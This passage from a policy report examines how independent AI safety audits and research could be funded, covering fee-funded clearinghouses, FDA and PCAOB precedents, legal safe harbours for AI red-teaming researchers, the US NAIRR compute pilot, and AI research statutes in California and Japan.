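| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations | Clearinghouse |
| Who pays | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Developer | All member developers, through a pool |
| Who sees the full report | Whoever the contract allows | Developer and Commerce Department | Developer and clearinghouse |
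| What the public sees | Whatever the contract allows | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Redacted report |

The bill would also protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. The main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if they get it wrong. This incentive would work better for ordinary accidents than for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

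The weakest part of the clearinghouse plan is that developers could choose whether to join, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out. If Larch left after a bad report, the pool would lose $5 million, enough for two and a half audits. The clearinghouse would then face the pressure that used to fall on Tern, and it might accredit more lenient firms to please its remaining members.

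Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that reviews must be mandatory for anyone releasing a frontier model in the United States. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. But a minimal audit is better than none for a company that would never have volunteered. The government could instead keep the scheme voluntary and buy AI systems only from members.

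Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body. The White House was able to remove the head of the Commerce Department's testing centre after four days, and it could put pressure on the clearinghouse too. Drawing auditors by lot would prevent officials from steering a case towards a friendly firm, but they could still influence which firms got accredited.

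### Independence and access in the auditing paper

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such auditors would need. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). The paper recommends auditing the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A test of one finished model could miss a dangerous system that the company uses only in-house.

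Auditors would therefore need to read incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of decisions, and to interview staff, as well as have technical access to a model. They would sometimes check how the company had used its computing power, in case it had trained an undisclosed system. As under the EU's rules, the company should not be able to watch the tests. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

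Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for all frontier AI. They say the leading developers should soon reach the second level, at which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The methods for the top two levels do not exist yet, so companies could not meet a government requirement to reach them today, but a government could pay for research to develop those methods.

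To protect independence, the paper recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that auditing firms keep consulting separate, and that people wait before moving between auditing firms and developers. It also warns against relying heavily on one client. Other industries usually limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to meet for frontier AI, so the paper suggests it may have to be higher. A firm that earned the same amount from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay.

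A pool would reduce this problem, since no single developer would supply an auditor's income, but auditors would then depend on whoever ran the pool. The paper calls for progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026. It lists insurers, regulators' funds, industry levies and payments from business customers as possible sources, but does not choose between them because there is little evidence about which works best. Anthropic also favours "pooled or government sources" in the long term, CNBC reports, though for now it pays directly for the evaluators that the consulting firm Accenture is placing inside the company.

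### Charging those who create the risk

The moral argument for a fee is that people who create a danger for profit should pay to control it. A chemical company buys its own filters, and a plant that can stay open only when its neighbours buy them probably costs society more than it is worth. Similarly, if a developer cannot afford the audit its model needs, perhaps it should not release the model. Developers would pass some of the cost on to customers, but those customers benefit from the model. With public funding, many taxpayers would be paying to make someone else's product safe.

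A developer can reply that its models also bring benefits it isn't paid for, such as scientific discoveries that other people use. If society charges developers for all the risks but gives them no credit for those benefits, it may get too little AI. This is a reasonable argument for subsidising useful applications of AI, but it does not show that a developer should get free safety checks.

Companies have sometimes organised inspection without waiting for the state. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection system. AI developers have less reason to found such an association themselves, because a faulty boiler was likely to wreck its owner's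 premises, whereas much of the harm from an AI system may fall on strangers.

If developers should pay, the state still has to organise the system, accredit auditors and punish companies that refuse access. Its duty is then to use public authority rather than to spend money. That duty may be harder to escape, because a government could not refuse on the grounds that hospitals need the money, as it could if it had to fund the testing itself.

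The sums look manageable. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, ten times the annual appropriation of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The economist Charles Jones has suggested taxing chips instead.

### Drug companies' fees and the FDA

Drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether their medicines can go on sale. Taxpayers covered the cost of reviews until Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, after years of complaints about delays. In fiscal 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data, and about $442,000 a year for each approved product that the programme covered. The FDA could waive the application fee for a small company's first application. Industry fees now supply about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for regulating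 human drugs.

The fees made reviews faster, mainly because the FDA could hire more reviewers. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (*Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, 2002). Approvals were already getting faster before 1992, but Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005) that the fees shortened approval times substantially further.

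The evidence on safety is mixed. According to the General Accounting Office, the FDA had withdrawn 3.10% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference too small to prove much. In return for the fees, the FDA had accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the estimates are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Still, it is plausible that a reviewer with two weeks left would settle doubts in the applicant's favour.

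If that explanation is right, the deadlines did more damage than the fees. The clearinghouse could charge developers without promising them an answer by their planned release date. But developers would push hard for that promise, because a month's delay can matter more to them than a few million dollars. Drug companies have influence over review deadlines because the FDA negotiates its performance goals with them each time the fee law comes up for renewal, usually every five years.

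For the first ten years, the law let the FDA spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. Companies wanted quick approvals and had less interest in paying someone to find problems afterwards. An AI fee that covered only tests before release would have the same flaw.

### Fees for the US audit oversight board

The other American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Nearly all of its 2025 budget of about $400 million came from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, with larger ones paying more. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the budget, so companies cannot reduce it by threatening to leave. *Financial Assurance*, a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, lists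 a similar board for AI auditors among ideas from public comments, and Brundage and colleagues recommend one.

The board's record gives little sign that fees have made it lenient. In 2023 its inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. However, most of the board's fees come from listed companies, while its inspectors judge accounting firms. An AI clearinghouse would take money from the developers whose models its auditors tested, which makes the FDA a closer comparison.

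The precedent is also limited because the fees pay only for the board. Each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, and the high rate of deficient audits suggests that an overseer cannot fully make up for this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act follows this model, with a government licence in place of the board. Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan would go further and take away the developer's choice of auditor.

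Fees do not protect an overseer from every kind of influence. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits that the board planned to inspect. The leaks involved board employees who later joined KPMG or hoped to. AI evaluators who hope to work for a developer face a similar temptation.

### Work that fees may not cover

The case for tax funding is strongest for work that no developer wants done. A developer may accept a test that helps it release a product, but it is less likely to volunteer money for a comparison that ranks its model last or a study of whether all current models share a dangerous flaw. Congress could make the levy compulsory and let an independent board spend it on such work. The levy would then effectively be a tax, but it would fall on the right companies.

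Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder problem for a clearinghouse. The original developer may pay for an audit, but thousands of people can then modify the model, and someone who removes its safeguards and reposts it will not apply for a new audit. Many of these models also come from companies outside American jurisdiction. Brundage and colleagues found little outside testing of Chinese frontier models and knew of none that took place before release.

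The US Superfund programme, which cleans up toxic sites, has dealt with a similar problem since 1980. When the government can find the polluters, it makes them pay. For abandoned sites, the programme relied heavily on special taxes on the oil and chemical industries until those taxes expired at the end of 1995. General taxpayers then took over more of the cost until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022. A levy on AI developers could pay for testing ownerless models in the same way. But the principle that risk creators should pay only weakly supports such a levy, because a company that keeps its own models secure did not create the risk from a rival's published one, and the public as a whole has at least as good a reason to pay.

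Taxes could also reduce evaluators' dependence on the industry, though not by themselves. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A tax-funded evaluator would still need access to the models, and its staff might still hope to work for a developer. Public money would be more useful for training new evaluators, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI. Audit fees could eventually cover that training, but somebody has to pay for it until there are enough auditors to earn those fees.

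### Legal protection for testers without a contract

Many researchers test AI systems without an invitation, using ordinary customer accounts. A researcher who tries to get dangerous answers out of a chatbot may break its terms of service, and the company could close the account or sue. American laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks add legal risks.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. In 2024, after examining the policies of seven leading developers, a group of researchers proposed a remedy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Companies would promise not to sue people or penalise their accounts for research done in good faith. Researchers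 would have to protect users' privacy and avoid harming anyone or disrupting the service. About 350 researchers signed an open letter in support, according to a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*.

Progress since then has been partial. The US Copyright Office acknowledged the gap in legal protection for AI research but declined to exempt it from the law on digital locks, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains. Researchers who study problems other than security, such as bias, are especially exposed to legal risk. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with friendly hackers, has since drawn up a standard promise of legal protection for AI research, which MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* describes. Researchers can rely on it only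 if the company they are testing has adopted it.

A legislature could give everyone the same protection at almost no public expense. The main difficulty is that a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would ensure that victims still have someone to hold liable. A law could also require testers to report flaws promptly and keep no more data than they need. Such a law would not give testers access to a model's internals or pay for their work, so it would complement funded audits rather than replace them.

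Governments have a stronger duty to provide this protection than to fund evaluators, because part of the threat to researchers comes from the government's own laws. A state that exempts a careful tester from prosecution is mostly refraining from harm, which is a negative duty. Stopping a company from suing a tester or closing their account requires more of the state, which would have to override a private contract. A small budget would not excuse a government from providing either protection.

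## Shared computing power: the US National AI Research Resource

A researcher can have a grant and legal protection and still lack the chips to run an experiment. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's main attempt to provide that computing power. Through it, the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives researchers and teachers access to computing time, data and AI models, many of which come from other agencies and companies. Congress has funded NAIRR but has never made it permanent.

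### From a plan to a pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required the NSF and the White House science office to lead a task force that would plan a shared resource, but it did not require anyone to build it. The task force published its plan in January 2023 and suggested starting with a pilot. It put the full cost at $2.6 billion over six years, according to the technology policy newsletter Hyperdimensional.

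President Biden ordered the NAIRR pilot in October 2023, and the NSF launched it in January 2024. Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot kept running. It was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. By then the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended making it a lasting programme. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre for NAIRR with a partner in Texas.

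The operations centre will build a single website for users, train them and coordinate the suppliers. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids, bars spending the award on research or on chips for researchers. It also makes continued payment depend on the agency's priorities, the centre's performance and the availability of funds, so the NSF has promised rather little even to the organisation that runs the scheme.

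The task force's cost estimate averages about $433 million a year. According to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Congress's spending package for fiscal 2026 set aside $30 million for the pilot, about 7% of that amount. The actual gap is smaller because companies donate computing time and the NSF also invests in supercomputers outside the pilot.

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent in law. Obernolte, who also sponsored the testing centre's bill, introduced the House version in March 2025, and it sat in committee for more than a year. Four senators from both parties reintroduced their version in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* lists what the resource would be required to offer, including computing power, datasets, training, places to test AI systems and "structured access" to models. The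 House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 in June. Like the testing centre's bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

The act would protect NAIRR from a president who wanted to close it, but a future Congress could keep the law and give NAIRR almost no funding.

### How researchers get computing time

The NSF leads a group of 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, who contribute in kind. The agencies supply time on publicly funded supercomputers, and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply resources. OpenAI and Anthropic also take part.

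Applicants write a request of up to three pages. Use of most of the hardware is measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one specialised chip running for one hour. According to NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, from the first round in 2024, reviewers would consider whether the project needed advanced computing, how much it would use and whether the team knew how to use it. Projects were meant to finish within six months. Teams had to send short progress updates and a final report, and the pilot posted each project's title and abstract online.

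The pilot had made more than 150 awards by late 2024. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in the pilot's first two and a half years. The NSF's announcement reports over 800 research projects.

None of these counts separates safety work from the rest, though researchers could estimate its share from the posted abstracts, as the Federation of American Scientists did for NSF grants. The pilot's stated priorities suggest that safety has become less prominent. The themes of the first call, reproduced by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024), included making models easier to interpret, protecting them against attack and checking that they meet safety guarantees. Applications of AI to medicine or the environment were listed after these. A later list, in Columbia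 University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, includes "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as one of five subject areas, alongside cancer treatment and manufacturing.

### What 200,000 GPU-hours can buy

The pilot gave one project, Hubble, 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, enough to run 64 chips day and night for about four months. Hubble is a set of language models for studying what AI systems memorise. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the time was worth $400,000.

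Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models in pairs. One model in each pair learned from ordinary English text, and the other from the same text with added passages, such as invented biographies, book extracts and questions from standard AI tests. The researchers randomly chose how often each passage would appear, from never to 256 times, to measure how repetition affected memorisation. They found that models memorise a password that appears once in their training text better when there is less text overall. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared early in training and was not repeated later. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of models memorising sensitive material by adding more ordinary text and putting the sensitive material first.

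Hubble falls within the pilot's category of safety and privacy, but it is a borderline case of AI safety research in the stricter sense of preventing serious harm. It still helps that research because other teams can use its models to test methods for making an AI system forget information, and a developer might use such methods to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon.

The allocation was tiny compared with what a frontier model needs, and Wei and colleagues had to divide it among more than a dozen models. Meta reported using about 31 million hours on a newer chip, the H100, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. An H100's rated speed for this work is about three times an A100's, so Meta used nearly 500 times as much computing as the pilot gave Hubble. If the computing used for leading models has continued to double every five months, a frontier model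 at the end of 2026 needs more than 25,000 times Hubble's allocation.

### Whether researchers are owed chips

Supporters of NAIRR argue that research should not be reserved for people who can buy chips. Obernolte fears that advanced work will happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, Roll Call reports. Cory Booker, one of the Senate sponsors, does not want a small number of companies to decide what AI research looks like. Both worry about what the public would lose. Another concern is fairness to researchers. A talented computer scientist at Southern Oregon University, which has few computing resources of its own, should perhaps have the same chance to test an idea as one at Stanford.

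Fairness to researchers seems too weak a reason to oblige a government to create public compute. A government doesn't wrong astronomers by failing to build a telescope, though it does wrong them if taxpayers have paid for one and it lets only its friends use it. The US government already owns some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it owes applicants a fair procedure for sharing them. But most of those machines were built for simulations, such as climate models, and fairness does not require the government to buy better ones for AI.

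It is also hard to say how much sharing would be enough. In early 2024, according to Hyperdimensional, Stanford had several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of that year. A public scheme could bring Southern Oregon's computing power closer to Stanford's at moderate cost, but it could not bring Stanford's close to Meta's. A Stanford team told Stanford HAI that its robotics project would have been impossible without the pilot's GPU-hours. If the aim is to help those who cannot pay, the people running the pilot should check whether a rich university could have paid for the computing itself.

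The public's interest in having outsiders check the companies' claims is a better basis for a duty. But that duty would only require governments to provide enough computing power for the checks, so it would not cover a project on crop disease, however good.

The other argument for public compute is that some safety experiments need large models, because a small one may lack the ability or behaviour a researcher wants to study. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fills 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A standard method of retraining all the parameters needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 chips, before counting the memory for the data. A university group without that many chips may be unable to find out whether retraining brings out a hidden ability, because methods that need less memory adjust only a small set of added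 parameters and might miss it.

For now, public compute mainly helps people who study models that anyone can download, because developers keep the parameters of most leading models secret. Even 200 chips would not let a researcher study a model they cannot get hold of. The CREATE AI Act's provision for structured access could widen access if developers agreed to take part, but the pilot has relied on voluntary contributions.

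### Compute for everyone or for safety researchers

A fair scheme is open to all fields and spreads its resources widely. This conflicts with the needs of safety research, because a scheme designed for large safety experiments would reject most applicants and give a few of them a great deal of computing power.

If the NSF spent the whole $30 million renting chips at $2 an hour, it would get 15 million GPU-hours. Divided equally among 900 teams, that is fewer than 17,000 hours each, about a twelfth of what Hubble received. The 15 million hours would be enough for 75 safety projects of Hubble's size, but they are only half the number used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which also ran on better chips.

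Hyperdimensional's case for NAIRR combines the two aims. It describes alignment and interpretability as unsolved scientific problems that need as many people as possible working on them, and argues that universities have the people but lack the computing power. This supports letting in people from outside the established safety groups, including beginners, but not giving computing time to everyone who does research with AI. Most of the projects the NSF has publicised have other purposes. Bates, in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, describes teams that design materials for batteries, model antibodies and make science videos accessible to deaf students. These projects may be excellent uses of public money, but the argument for funding them is the same as for funding science in general.

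If a scheme were open only to safety researchers, officials would have to decide what counts as safety, and applicants would learn to describe their projects accordingly. Beginners could not practise on other subjects first. Reserving part of the computing time for safety and leaving the rest open to competition would avoid most of these problems. Reviewers would still have to judge what belonged in the reserved part, but a mistake would do an applicant less harm, because a rejected project could compete for the rest. Attaching computing time to safety grants, as Britain's Alignment Project does, achieves much the same thing with less administration.

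If the government has a duty here, it is probably to provide the reserved part. The reasons for funding the open part are the general reasons for supporting science, which leave a legislature free to fund a different scientific project instead, such as a telescope.

### Too small to matter

Critics can object that public compute is too small to make a difference. Those 15 million GPU-hours are equivalent to running about 1,700 chips for a year, half a percent of the number Meta expected to own in 2024. On this view, the money makes research look independent while companies still make all the important discoveries.

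Hubble is a good reply because it produced useful research without the computing power needed to build a leading commercial model. Wei and colleagues deliberately chose model sizes that academics could manage, and trained their largest models on a thirtieth as much text as Llama 3. They still established how repetition affects memorisation, which is hard to learn by studying a finished commercial model because nobody outside the company knows exactly what text it was trained on.

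Safety researchers do need access to the largest models, however. Hubble's findings might not hold for models thousands of times larger, and some dangers may appear only at that scale. Buying more public chips is a poor remedy, because the government would have to spend as much as the companies to keep up. Access to the companies' own models would cost far less, so the gap in computing power is a reason to put evaluation access ahead of a very large public cluster.

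### Public money for chip and cloud companies

Governments have few sellers to choose from when they buy computing power. If Congress funded the full $2.6 billion plan, much of the money would probably go to Nvidia and the large cloud companies, which are among the richest in the world and have little need for a subsidy.

At present, most of the help goes from companies to the pilot, through donations. These donations have drawbacks too. Spare computing time may cost a company much less than its advertised value, and students who learn on one company's tools may go on to buy them. Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects with IBM, Red Hat* introduces eight NAIRR projects that Red Hat and IBM joined as partners. One combines specialised models for writing code, which is plainly useful to a software business. A company could also stop donating if researchers used its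 credits for work that embarrassed it.

Paying for the computing would make researchers more independent than accepting it as a gift, even though the companies would then profit. Public hospitals buy medicines from profitable drug companies, and those profits are no reason to stop treating patients. The sensible response is to buy through competitive bids and to own some of the machines. Hyperdimensional says that renting costs significantly more than owning in the long run.

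### Research that speeds up AI

The worry that alignment grants may also make AI more capable applies more strongly to a scheme open to every field. The code-writing project is an example.

Much of what the pilot supports is less worrying than that. A team that uses AI to find a better battery material adds to what people can do with AI, but does little to make the models themselves more powerful. The projects that do improve models are so small compared with the companies' own efforts that they are unlikely to speed up the leading developers by much. It is hard to argue both that public compute is trivial and that it accelerates AI.

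This reply is good but incomplete, because an idea can matter more than the computing power behind it. If a student with 5,000 GPU-hours discovers a cheaper way to train models, every company can use it at full scale the next month. Officials could refuse computing time to projects that mainly aim to improve performance, but they would lose some safety findings that come out of such work. Reserving a share of computing time for safety research at least ensures that the scheme does not mostly speed up the development of more capable AI.

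### Credits instead of chips

Many safety studies only require asking an existing model questions. If a conversation costs one cent, the $400,000 that Hubble's computing was worth would buy 40 million conversations, or a million for each of forty research groups, and none of the groups would need an engineer to run a cluster. Credits are the better purchase for questions such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

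Even unlimited conversations with a company's model could not have replaced Hubble, though, because Wei and colleagues had to control what their models learned. Credits also leave researchers dependent on the company, whereas a model downloaded by a university stays the same, so another team can repeat the experiment years later.

The pilot already offers both chips and credits, and it could let applicants choose between them by giving each project a budget in dollars. A researcher who only needed to ask a model questions would then have no reason to request a supercomputer.

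### Hardware that ages

Chips lose their value quickly, so a cluster that a government buys may be outdated before researchers have used it much. The NSF expects its next large academic machine, Horizon, to have 100 times the AI computing capability of its current largest, Frontera. The computing used to train leading models doubles every five months, so it grows a hundredfold in under three years.

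Whether this is a reason to rent depends on how fast rental prices fall. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million to buy and $5 million a year to run, so owning it for five years costs $125 million. Renting the same capacity costs $40 million in the first year. If rental prices fall by 30% a year, five years of rent costs about $111 million, which is less than owning. If they fall by only 10% a year, it costs about $164 million. Hyperdimensional's claim that owning is cheaper therefore holds only if rental prices fall slowly enough.

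Old chips also remain useful for research that does not need to match the frontier. In 2025, for example, Wei and colleagues published results from Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020. A government can limit its losses further by buying in stages. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, recommended choosing groups of pilot projects over time because the technology changes so fast. Ageing hardware is a good argument against spending the $2.6 billion all at once, but a much weaker one against spending some of it every year.

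### The Genesis Mission and the science budget

NAIRR competes for money with the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Department of Energy has led it since its launch in November 2025. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million, nearly ten times the NAIRR pilot's $30 million, for teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to apply AI to more than 20 national challenges, such as nuclear energy and advanced manufacturing.

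The president's 2027 budget request would have cut the NSF's funding from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, while seeking $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. In *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, said that Genesis was worth funding but could not replace the NSF's work. The NSF replied that Genesis and NAIRR were complementary and both essential.

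NAIRR and Genesis have different purposes, though they may complement each other. NAIRR's stated goals include interpretability, security and trust, and its users propose their own projects. Genesis aims mainly to double the productivity of American research, and the government sets the challenges. A government could therefore spend generously on Genesis without doing anything to meet any duty to support safety research.

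The cut would also have made free computing time less useful. A doctoral student needs a salary as well as GPU-hours, and NSF grants pay many of those salaries. Eric Yu, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that a funding shortage had led its computer science department to limit recruitment to three graduate research scholars. If a government owes researchers the means to study AI safety, it has to fund salaries as well as computing time.

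Congress has so far resisted the cut. It largely rejected a similar request for 2026, and its committees responded to the new request by proposing much higher funding.

| NSF budget | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 8.75 |
| President's request for 2027 | 4.0 |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | 7.0 |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | 8.8 |

The House figure would still be a 20% cut, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in April in *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding*. The Senate figure, published in November in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would keep the agency's budget level. Both chambers also rejected the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Senate's draft would instead allow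 up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices.

Genesis is also drawing on the NSF's own money. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* reports that the NSF announced more than $400 million for test beds and $100 million for datasets in July 2026, when the programme expanded to 20 agencies. Safety researchers might be able to use some of these, but the agency presented them as a contribution to scientific discovery. So even if Congress protects the NSF's total budget, very little of it may reach safety work unless Congress reserves money for that purpose.

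None of the 2027 figures is final because Congress has not finished its spending bills. A temporary law has kept most programmes at 2026 levels since October, but it expires on 11 December. In early December, negotiators were working on another extension into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran military*. An extension on the same terms would protect NAIRR from a cut for a few months, but would not raise its funding towards the $433 million a year in the task force's plan.

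## Statutes that promise support: California, Japan and South Korea

Congress funds its shared computing scheme but has never made it permanent in law. California, by contrast, passed a law in September 2025 to plan a public computing cluster, but the planning cannot start until the Legislature funds it. Japan and South Korea have also written support for AI research into law, and their laws cover much more than computing power. All these laws specify who is responsible for acting, which moral arguments for funding safety research usually leave open, but none specifies how much the government must spend.

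### California's plan for a public cluster

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, mainly regulates large developers of frontier models, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. One section sets up a consortium that "shall develop" a framework for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. The state's Government Operations Agency "shall submit" the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027.

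The report must estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, suggest funding sources, and recommend how to decide which users and projects to support. It must also cover California's existing computing infrastructure, the cluster's governance, any deals with companies and two questions about the workforce. The consortium would have 14 unpaid members. The agency's secretary would appoint eight researchers and technical experts, and legislative leaders would choose the other six from trade unions and public interest groups. The consortium would dissolve after submitting the report.

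Even if all this happened on time, the law would require the state only to produce a plan for the cluster, not to build it. The law does specify that CalCompute must have a "fully owned and hosted" platform, with staff to run it and train its users, and that the consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place it within the University of California.

The section's last clause makes the whole section, including the duty to plan, operative "only upon an appropriation". Until the Legislature provides that money, there is no consortium and nobody is required to produce a report.

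The Legislature does not seem to have released any money for CalCompute. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, noted that the state had not appointed the consortium and could not do so without an appropriation. In August the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, still showed nothing filed. In September lawmakers passed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026), which amended the budget. One amended item gives the Government Operations Agency $17 million, all for community and leadership organisations. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) lists individual items, such as $5 million for stadium lighting at Berkeley, but none for CalCompute. The agency has other budget lines, which could include a small sum for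 CalCompute. Even then, the state would have less than four weeks left to appoint 14 people and publish their report.

If the deadline passes without a report, probably nobody will have broken the law. The agency owes the report only once it receives the money, which the Legislature never promised. Contract lawyers call a promise "illusory" if the person making it is free not to perform it. SB 53 comes close to this, except that the duty to report falls on the agency, which cannot act without the money, while the Legislature decides whether to provide it.

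SB 1047, a stricter California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same wording. It would have created the same consortium with a deadline one year earlier, and the consortium would also have depended on an appropriation.

### Two reports due on the same day

SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by the same deadline of 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions, such as "frontier model", still fit the technology, and to recommend any changes. This duty does not depend on an appropriation.

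In spring 2026 the department requested one permanent post and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants to carry out SB 53, partly to ensure it met its statutory deadlines (Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5, *Agenda*, 2026). The governor's proposed budget also included $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, which enforces the law against developers (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). Together, officials requested about $3.2 million to carry out the rest of SB 53. Committee staff recommended leaving the latter two requests open.

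The subcommittee's agenda lists no request for CalCompute. It does include the Government Operations Agency's request for $3.6 million and ten positions to run a new Office of Civil Rights, which two other laws passed in 2025 created.

Cost is unlikely to explain the difference, because a temporary committee of unpaid members should be cheaper than an office with ten staff. More likely, officials with an unconditional duty ask for money because they need it to avoid breaking the law. The condition in SB 53 removes that pressure, because the agency can do nothing and still comply. The evidence is only a handful of budget requests, though, and the governor may have cared more about the other programmes.

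### Japan's duty to take "necessary" measures

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in June 2025 and, according to the OECD, took full effect on 1 September. It makes the national government "responsible for" planning and carrying out measures to promote AI research and use, in the words of the government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025).

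Article 11 provides that the government "is to promote" research, from basic science to practical applications. Under Article 12 it "is to take necessary measures" to expand large computing facilities and datasets and share them widely with research institutes and businesses. Article 10 provides that the government "is to take necessary legislative, or financial measures" to put these policies into practice.

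The translation uses both "must" and the weaker "is to". Businesses that use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, and the government "must respect" the independence of university researchers, but the provisions on government spending use only "is to". The word "necessary" also lets the government judge how much to do. Closing every shared facility would be hard to defend under Article 12, but a government could buy a single modest supercomputer and claim to have complied. The act has no penalties, so even the duties that use "must" depend on voluntary compliance.

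The translation of Japan's AI law does not contain the word "safety". The nearest equivalents are duties to issue guidelines for the "appropriate" development and use of AI, and to study cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights and consider responses. Alignment research could qualify for support as a kind of AI research, but so could research on commercial products such as shopping assistants. Japan's Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the law: Japan was lagging behind in AI, and many citizens were worried about the technology. The clauses on research and shared facilities mostly address the lag.

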